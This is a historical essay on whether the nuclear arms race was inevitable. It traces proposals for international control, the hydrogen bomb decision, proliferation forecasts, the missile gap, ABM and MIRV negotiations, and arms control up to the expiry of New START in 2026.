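People who agreed that the bomb would spread drew very different conclusions. Franck and his colleagues wanted an international agreement, enforced by controls starting with uranium mining. They feared that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, so they proposed first showing it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

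They also considered what to do if an agreement was hopeless. A race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so in that case they advised the government to put off using the bomb, and perhaps even showing it, and to increase its lead while other countries were still guessing. The only other protection they could think of was to scatter American industry and the people of the big cities across the country. Their premise was that other countries would inevitably gain the knowledge to build a bomb. It supported either sharing control or lengthening the head start, depending on whether they assumed other governments would come to an agreement.

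Some people concluded from the same premise that the United States should go to war. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a man who heard the philosopher Bertrand Russell argue that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that a far worse war would follow, and that the United States should therefore attack first. Several American generals and newspaper columnists also favoured using force while the United States was the only country with the bomb.

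### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to prepare for talks at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Five consultants did most of the work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and the only nuclear physicist among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called for a plan to be in place before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped". The consultants argued for acting quickly because it would soon be too late.

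The consultants first studied a ban enforced by inspectors and concluded that it would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner intended. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* cites an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind, since they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each nation would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

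The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own the uranium mines, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Nations and private companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and science, run small research reactors, and generate power with fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or diluted so that it was no use for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants.

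The plan changed what inspectors had to prove. Under a simple ban, a government could say that its new uranium mine was for power stations, and inspectors would have to show that it was lying. The plan made it a violation for anyone except the Authority to open a mine, so other countries could treat the mine itself as a "red light". This worked only because large-scale atomic energy required uranium, and rich deposits of it were known in only a few places. The consultants admitted that control would have been vastly harder if people could have got the energy from clay or iron.

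Because a government might still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, the plan spread them among countries so that none would start far ahead in a new arms race if the system collapsed. The plan's designers thought a nation that seized the denatured fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe object that denaturing isn't technically possible. That is too strong for uranium, which can be diluted with a heavier form of the metal, but broadly right for plutonium, so the plan would have given less warning than its designers believed.

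The hardest problem was the order of the steps. The United States would reveal what it knew in stages, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as one year of the five it would need to build a bomb.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan and changed it. He added fixed penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape them. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, and he gave mining and refining back to private industry. In its history of the bomb project, OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information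 office, counts the penalties as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe also consider the survey important, because the United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, raised the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

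Baruch spoke at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any. His proposal kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that in November he approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position. The documents do not show that he wanted an agreement, and in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

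Historians disagree about whom to blame. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses Stalin, who would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. R. Gordon Arneson, an American official who worked on the negotiations, said in an oral history for the Truman Library that the dispute over the veto "loused up everything", though he also thought that it made no difference, because Moscow would have refused every part of the plan. (Baruch telephoned him some fifteen years later and conceded that the critics of his position on the veto had been right.)

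Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes and removing one would probably not have changed the result. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown an attacker where to find the Soviet plants. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe.

The dates support this view. Stalin started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's changes can't have caused it, though they made it easier for Stalin to refuse the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Each government's rivalry claim about the other seems to have been accurate, as in the version of the two-state game where both race whatever anyone says.

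### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 started an argument in Washington about whether to respond by building a much larger weapon. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy forms of hydrogen, mainly deuterium. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is how large a weapon someone can deliver.

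The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but advised against starting one. Its members had no general objection to nuclear weapons, and in the same report they recommended studying how to make more bomb material and working harder to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

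Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex that said the United States should never build the Super, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They answered the rivalry claim by arguing that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Most versions of that claim assume that a side that holds back alone will suffer badly. The majority denied this, so their advice did not depend on Soviet good faith.

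The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi signed a minority annex. They called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb and others would very probably detect the explosion. According to the committee's main report, only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust collected by its aircraft.

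Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, was in Europe and missed the meeting. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refrain from it.

### Truman's decision

Supporters of the Super included the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss told Truman that moral objections were unlikely to stop a government of atheists from building the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, said that the United States would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the weapon and the country did not.

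Truman asked for advice from Acheson, now Secretary of State, Lilienthal, now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer and other opponents, and is said to have wondered afterwards how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Arneson, who worked for Acheson on the question, recalled that everyone on the State Department's team felt there "really wasn't any choice". If the United States didn't build the bomb, he said, the Russians certainly would, and so would the British, the French and "maybe even Pakistan".

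The three advisers saw Truman on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. According to a 1969 article by Arneson, Lilienthal began to explain his doubts and Truman interrupted to ask whether the Russians could do it. All three said yes, and Truman replied that in that case there was no choice. In Lilienthal's diary, Truman instead said that there had been so much excited talk in Congress and elsewhere that he had no real alternative. Nearly two weeks earlier, Truman had told an aide that the Joint Chiefs' paper made a lot of sense to him.

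Truman's question about the Russians therefore probably didn't settle the matter that day. The rivalry claim seems to have mainly influenced the Joint Chiefs and Acheson before the meeting, and at the meeting it ended the discussion. It also didn't address the argument of the committee's majority, which had accepted that the Soviet Union might succeed but held that the United States would still be safe. To answer that argument, Truman's advisers needed to explain what the country would lose by waiting.

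In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), Truman told the public he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic ...", including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. This wording made a new commitment sound routine. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. By then the British had arrested the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, who had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, and American military planners feared that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

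### Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark

During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the fuel would probably fail to burn in the design scientists had in mind when Truman made his decision. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better approach, a two-stage bomb in which radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel before that fuel ignites. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition.

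In 1954 Oppenheimer had to explain this change to a government board that was considering whether to revoke his security clearance, in part over his 1949 advice. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing", but said the 1951 design was so good technically that nobody could object to it on technical grounds. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

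People often quote Oppenheimer's remark as an admission that technology has its own momentum. It is good evidence about scientists, several of whom worked on a weapon they had condemned, although the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 also changed some minds. It can't explain the government's decision, because Truman gave his orders about a year before the "sweet" design existed. Oppenheimer was also defending his loyalty, so he had good reason to present his earlier opposition as a technical judgement that new facts had made out of date.

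### What the Soviet Union was doing

When Truman's advisers said that the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, they knew almost nothing about the Soviet work on one, which had begun several years earlier. By 1946 a small group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich was studying the idea. In the spring of 1948 Soviet intelligence received new material on the American Super from Fuchs, and in June the government ordered more research and brought in a second team, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. Within months Sakharov thought of the "Layer Cake", in which layers of fusion fuel and uranium surround an atomic bomb. His design owed little to Fuchs, whose information mostly concerned the Super, which did not work. The main thing Soviet leaders learned from Fuchs about the hydrogen bomb was that the Americans were interested in it.

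| Date | Country | Test | Approximate explosive power, in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, a two-stage device the size of a small building | 10 million |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | King, a very large atomic bomb without fusion stages | 500,000 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake | 400,000 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage bomb | 1.6 million |

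The American lead was therefore nine months if the Layer Cake counts as a hydrogen bomb, and three years if it does not. The Layer Cake used fusion, but most of its energy came from fission, and its designers could not have made it much more powerful. Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955.

The rivalry claim was accurate about the Layer Cake, which the Soviet Union was already developing more than a year before Truman's decision. The claim is harder to judge for the two-stage bomb. Soviet physicists worked out that design in 1954, after the Mike test had shown that explosions that large were possible. Some of them later said they had learned nothing useful from the test's debris. American decisions did affect the pace of Soviet work. Less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to go beyond research and build a hydrogen bomb.

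The advisory committee had been too hopeful in doubting that the Soviets would have a Super within ten years, but its judgment about American safety was better. King, which used no fusion stage, was more powerful than the Layer Cake, and the United States exploded it nine months earlier. The physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. He argued that the United States could have waited for the Soviet test of 1953 before starting, and still had a two-stage bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union or soon after. In the meantime, he argued, its large atomic bombs would have protected it.

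### Was a test ban a missed chance?

An agreement not to test hydrogen bombs might have made waiting safer. In 1952 a State Department panel, again chaired by Oppenheimer, discussed postponing the Mike test and seeking such an agreement with the Soviet Union. The panel's secretary was McGeorge Bundy, who later became President Kennedy's national security adviser. In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, Bundy argued that the United States had missed a chance to stop the hydrogen bomb.

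A test ban would have avoided most of the difficulties of the Baruch Plan. It would have required no foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and no transfer of mines, and neither country would have had to give up a weapon it already had. A test of a very large bomb would have been hard to hide. A country could have continued its calculations, but it would have had little confidence in a two-stage bomb it had never tested.

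The usual reply is that Soviet work was already under way. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen any American decision to hold back as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. A ban on hydrogen tests alone might also have led to disputes over the Layer Cake, which Soviet negotiators could have called an improved atomic bomb.

The Soviets began serious work in 1948, so an American example of restraint could not have kept them from starting. That date is a weaker objection to a test ban, because a country can stop a programme before its first test, and in 1950 neither side was close to testing a hydrogen bomb. Sakharov's opinion is a stronger objection, but he was writing about one-sided American restraint while Stalin ruled, and Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the Layer Cake was ready. The United States had not proposed a ban to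 Moscow when Truman let the Mike test go ahead on schedule, three days before the 1952 presidential election.

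## The spread of nuclear weapons and the arms race, 1958 to 2026

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and few people still hoped to prevent their development. People now argued about how many countries would get nuclear weapons and how many weapons each would build.

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, said on the front page of the New York Times that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling (2005) recalls the prediction in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, and adds that nobody seemed to find it extravagant. Snow's reasoning was statistical. If enough countries made enough bombs, some would go off within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness.

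President John F. Kennedy made the better-known forecast on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

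Snow and Kennedy each attached a condition, so neither claimed plainly that the outcome was inevitable. Snow made an exception for a drastic cut in weapons. Kennedy said "unless we are successful", meaning in getting the test ban.

### How the forecasts turned out

Snow was wrong, because the nuclear powers did not cut their arsenals in the 1960s and the war he predicted still did not come. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world total at roughly 20,000 warheads when he spoke and about 70,300 at the peak in 1986. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union came close over Cuba in October 1962, less than two years after Snow's warning.

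The absence of nuclear war from 1960 to 2026 is strong evidence against Snow's certainty that one would come within ten years, but very weak evidence that the weapons were safe. If his certainty is taken as a 95% chance of war within a decade, the risk would have been about 26% a year, and the chance of avoiding war for all 66 years would have been less than three in a billion. At a risk of 1% a year, that chance would have been slightly better than even.

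Kennedy's numbers were also much too high.

| Year | Number Kennedy feared | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4: United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, with China and (almost certainly) Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6, or 7 with India, which tested a device in 1974 |
| 2026 | | 9, with India, Pakistan and North Korea |

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

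Some countries also gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them all around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had returned them to Russia by 1996. Libya abandoned its bomb programme in 2003. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas reports in *The Oracles of Proliferation* (2011) that 28 countries had dropped their nuclear ambitions by 2010 and only ten had ever built a bomb. His figures overstate restraint because his list of 39 countries includes some that never decided to seek a bomb. He also treats the three former Soviet republics as nuclear powers, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Even so, most countries that considered building a bomb did not build one, and most countries never considered it.

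### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy's forecast could have been too high because he misjudged what other countries wanted, or because his warning led people to act. He used it to argue for a test ban. In March 1963 the talks were stuck because the United States wanted seven inspections of suspicious tremors a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. That summer the negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty they signed in August banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Kennedy cited the spread of weapons when he presented the treaty to the public, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. He had wanted a ban well before March, partly because of radioactive fallout, so the forecast was not the origin of his policy.

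The 1963 test ban did little directly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. India tested underground in 1974, which the treaty allowed. Israel and South Africa built bombs without any confirmed test.

China's bomb alarmed Washington more than any forecast had. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to advise on the spread of nuclear weapons. Some officials thought the United States might have to accept the spread, and perhaps even help friendly countries such as India and Japan get their own bombs. In January 1965 the committee rejected this view. It warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" and urged Johnson to seek a treaty. Pelopidas says its report was among the first to describe the spread of the bomb as a chain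 reaction.

The committee came close to claiming, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan had in 1946, that control was still possible but soon would not be. Johnson did not adopt the report at once, but over the next three years his government moved towards the report's recommendations. It dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, to which the Soviet Union objected, and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968.

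The treaty is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, accept international inspection of their nuclear materials, and are entitled to share in civilian nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

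It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains the gap between the forecast spread of nuclear weapons and the actual spread. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under heavy American pressure. American officials acted partly out of fear that one new nuclear state in Asia would lead to others, so in these cases the warning about proliferation probably helped to prevent it. Sweden's government gave up its bomb research in the 1960s after a long public argument over cost, morality and whether a small arsenal would make the country safer. Swedes had mostly reached this decision themselves, though the treaty made it easier to keep to.

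Egypt fits the chain-reaction theory worst. Pelopidas points out that it abandoned its nuclear ambitions in the early 1970s, after losing the 1967 war and after Israel's programme had become better known. It had no firm Soviet promise of protection. If one country's bomb forces its neighbour to build one, Egypt should have been among the first to follow. Kennedy's forecast therefore seems to have been partly a warning that people heeded and partly an overestimate of how many governments wanted the bomb.

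### Pelopidas's charge against the experts

Pelopidas argues that the mistake lasted longer than the forecasts and made policy worse. He had already complained in *On Fatalism in Nuclear Proliferation Studies* (2010) that most experts treated growth in the number of nuclear powers as a law of history. He blames the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. Biologists use it for cells multiplying by division, which involves no decision, so anyone who takes the metaphor seriously will tend to forget that governments decide whether to build bombs.

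He describes several effects on policy. Disarmament looked utopian because it went against the supposed direction of history, so experts recommended slowing the spread and seldom considered reversing it. They concentrated on denying countries the materials and equipment to build a bomb, though this failed to stop two poor countries, Pakistan and North Korea. They credited American promises of protection with keeping allies from building bombs, though Britain and France built them despite such promises and South Africa gave up its weapons without one. They were also slow to believe good news. When American troops found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria, destroyed them just before the invasion or buried them.

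Other researchers agree with him about the forecasts. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed predictions made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the Cold War began and found them persistently inaccurate and mostly too pessimistic.

The charge about policy is weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most important counterexample, because it was a political innovation that dealt with what governments wanted, and it came from people who believed in the chain reaction. Pelopidas also mostly infers what the belief must have led officials to do, and seldom traces a particular decision back to it. Experts could reasonably reply, too, that the two possible errors are not equally bad. A government that worries about a bomb programme that never comes wastes some effort, while one that overlooks a real programme may discover it too late. (Iraq is the obvious objection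 to this reply, since that false alarm contributed to a war.)

Expert opinion also varied more than he suggests. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, an analyst admitted having joined in the warnings of a cascade and said that the actual spread had been "limited and slow". A reviewer on Arms Control Wonk (2011) praised a two-volume collection by specialists for rebutting the assumption of cascades. Expertise also seems to help in forecasting proliferation. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years, found that specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would seek the bomb, but no better at predicting changes to borders.

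### The missile gap

The two largest arsenals grew fast while the number of nuclear powers grew slowly. American politicians justified much of the early growth by citing a "missile gap" that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop and Kennedy, then a senator, warned that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. Kennedy repeated the warning in his 1960 presidential campaign.

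American satellites then photographed the Soviet Union. By September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers. The true number was four, while the United States had several dozen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap, and the White House quickly played down the remark.

The government nevertheless went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara gave an unusually frank explanation in 1967. He said the Soviet Union had been able to build a large missile force, and the United States had insured itself against that possibility although nobody had evidence that the Soviets planned to build one. With better information, he said, the United States would not have needed so many weapons. He did not mention the political pressure for more missiles. The Air Force had asked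 for far more than 1,000, and by several accounts McNamara chose that number as the lowest he could get Congress to accept.

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 long-range missiles, more than the United States. By responding to a Soviet force that did not exist, the United States had given Moscow a reason to build one, and McNamara himself came close to calling the missile gap a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Soviet leaders had other reasons, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962, when they were far behind, and nobody knows how many missiles they would have built if the United States had stopped at 300. The missile gap passes only half of Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Many people misunderstood what was happening, but there is little evidence that the outcome would otherwise have been different.

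### McNamara's "mad momentum" and the ABM Treaty

McNamara gave this explanation in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. The same speech contains the most famous statement that the arms race had escaped control, his description of "a kind of mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry". If a weapon worked, he said, people in many places would press the government to buy more of it than the country needed.

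He spent most of the speech arguing that the United States should not build a large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to defend against Soviet missiles. He said it might cost $40 billion and would not work, because the Soviet Union could add enough warheads to get through it, and that both countries would end up with more weapons and be no safer. He then announced that the United States would build a smaller system against China, which had not yet deployed any missiles able to reach America.

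In this case, the momentum came from identifiable people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful senators wanted a missile defence. Johnson expected to run for re-election in 1968 and did not want Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. In June he and McNamara had tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on defences, but Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong. Johnson then decided to go ahead. McNamara, who disagreed, seems to have used the speech to keep the system small. In his remark about momentum, he was warning against the decision he was announcing, which is almost the opposite of using technology as an excuse.

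The momentum could also be resisted. The Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near big cities, and residents of the suburbs of Chicago, Seattle and Boston objected to having the warheads nearby. President Richard Nixon moved the planned sites away from cities in 1969, and the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site each. The American site, in North Dakota, ran for only a few months before Congress closed it.

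The treaty lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002. It worked partly because a national missile defence needs very large radars, which take years to build and are easy to see from a satellite. Neither country had to admit inspectors, and each could expect plenty of warning if the other cheated. In the two-state game, this raised the payoff of holding back alone. The weakness of the technology also helped, because neither country lost much by giving up a defence that probably would not work.

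### Multiple warheads

The two governments had a similar opportunity with another weapon but did not take it. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States began flight-testing these missiles in August 1968 and deployed the first in June 1970.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles and has only half as many. Now put three warheads on each missile. The attacker can aim two warheads at every silo with 667 missiles and still have 333 left, with 999 warheads on them. Both sides now have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even though neither has built a single extra missile. (Submarines, which an attacker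 cannot easily find, made the real situation less dangerous than this.)

Critics saw the danger in time. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution asking Nixon to propose a joint halt to such weapons, when the arms talks that produced the ABM Treaty were just beginning. A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to check, since each country could watch the other's missile tests from outside its borders. But the American proposal added inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. Neither side tried hard to compromise. The agreement of 1972 limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads per missile.

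The Soviet Union first tested its own MIRVs in 1973, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the decade. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

### What drove the arms race

MIRVs became the main example in a dispute about whether weapons technology drives its own development. Herbert York, a former laboratory director who later defended the advice against building the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that the United States had started most rounds of the arms race. He thought its leaders were rich, anxious and surrounded by technologists who exaggerated threats and then offered to meet them. He did not think they were especially aggressive. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, went further in *Nuclear Illusion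 and Reality* (1982). He argued that the need for a new weapon usually began with a technician in a laboratory, and that military commanders justified it afterwards.

Both men had worked inside the system, and later events gave them some support. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones. The directors of the two American weapons laboratories met him and argued that they could not keep the existing weapons reliable without testing. Carter retreated, and one director, Harold Agnew, later took credit for changing his mind.

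Ted Greenwood looked at the same kind of evidence in *Making the MIRV* (1975) and found no single cause for the decision to put several warheads on one missile. Several groups of engineers thought of the idea at about the same time, partly from work on launching more than one satellite with one rocket. The Air Force wanted to hit more targets, and the Navy wanted a bigger role for its submarines. McNamara's staff liked the idea because it gave the Air Force more warheads without more missiles. Officials also expected multiple warheads to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence, which was the reason they usually gave in public.

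That reason largely disappeared in 1972, when the ABM Treaty limited the Soviet defence to a token force, but the programme continued. To York, this looked like a technology continuing after its purpose had gone. Greenwood argued that it continued because its other purposes remained. His explanation is better because it also accounts for the weapons that laboratories and contractors wanted but did not get. One was a nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent about 15 years and a billion dollars before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. York had opposed it as a Pentagon official.

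The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made a related case about missile guidance in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Missiles became steadily more accurate for decades. MacKenzie interviewed the engineers and found that this depended on who was paying, though many people saw it as the natural course of the technology. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos, so it paid for accuracy. The Navy's first submarine missiles were meant for cities, so it accepted much less accuracy. Airlines bought guidance systems based on the same principles, but once the error was down to about a nautical mile per hour of flight, they preferred to spend on reliability. MacKenzie accepted that technologies follow persistent paths, but he thought they persist partly because engineers and their backers expect them to, and so put their money and careers into the next step.

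York and Zuckerman were right that laboratories create options and lobby for them, sometimes successfully, but they did not show that a government could not refuse.

### Can people forget how to make a bomb?

In a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, as in a recipe, from tacit knowledge, such as knowing by feel when dough is right. People learn tacit knowledge by doing the work alongside someone who already knows how.

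American weapons designers said in interviews that the computer programs used to model a bomb were never complete. Designers needed judgment to know when to trust the results, and they acquired it over years of comparing their predictions with actual tests. If testing stopped and nobody designed new weapons, the people with this judgment would eventually retire, and the documents they left would not be enough to replace them.

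MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew evidence from how the bomb spread. If written information were enough to build one, later programmes should have been much easier than the first. The planners of Los Alamos had expected to need about a hundred scientists, and ended up with thousands of staff. Britain had scientists who had worked there, but still took more than five years to build its own bomb after deciding to do so in 1947. Pelopidas adds that bomb projects have failed more often as nuclear technology has spread, and that recent successful projects have taken longer than earlier ones. Poverty, sanctions and the need for secrecy explain some of these failures and delays, so the pattern is only moderate evidence that skill is the obstacle.

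A better example came after their article, in the 2000s, when the United States wanted to refurbish an old warhead that contained a secret material code-named Fogbank. The factory had closed, most of its staff had left, and they had kept few records of the process. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method, but the product was not right. They eventually found that the original material had contained an essential impurity that its makers had not known about.

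The engineers did solve the problem, but it took several years and a good deal of money. They had samples of the old material and knew that someone had once made it. A country that had given up its weapons would have the same advantages. The simplest type of atomic bomb, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, also takes much less skill to build than a modern warhead, and South Africa built its bombs this way with a fairly small team. Nuclear disarmament would therefore not make it impossible to build the bomb again, but it could lengthen the time between a decision to build and a working weapon, giving other countries a chance to notice and respond. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to gain a similar delay by controlling uranium.

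### Arms control after New START

The world has far fewer warheads than it did in 1986. Kristensen and colleagues, whose estimates governments and journalists widely use, note that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, although officials like to credit recent agreements. Some of it happened without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts. This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of one side going first and its rival following. The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because the Cold War was over and both men feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons as it broke up.

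New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, but not because anyone had found its limits unworkable. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, wrote in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Donald Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while they worked out a replacement, and that no negotiations had begun by December.

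The American government wants the next agreement to include China. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, against military stockpiles of 4,400 in Russia and 3,700 in the United States. China's arsenal is also growing faster than any other, and Americans who want to deploy more warheads cite this growth as their reason. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now.

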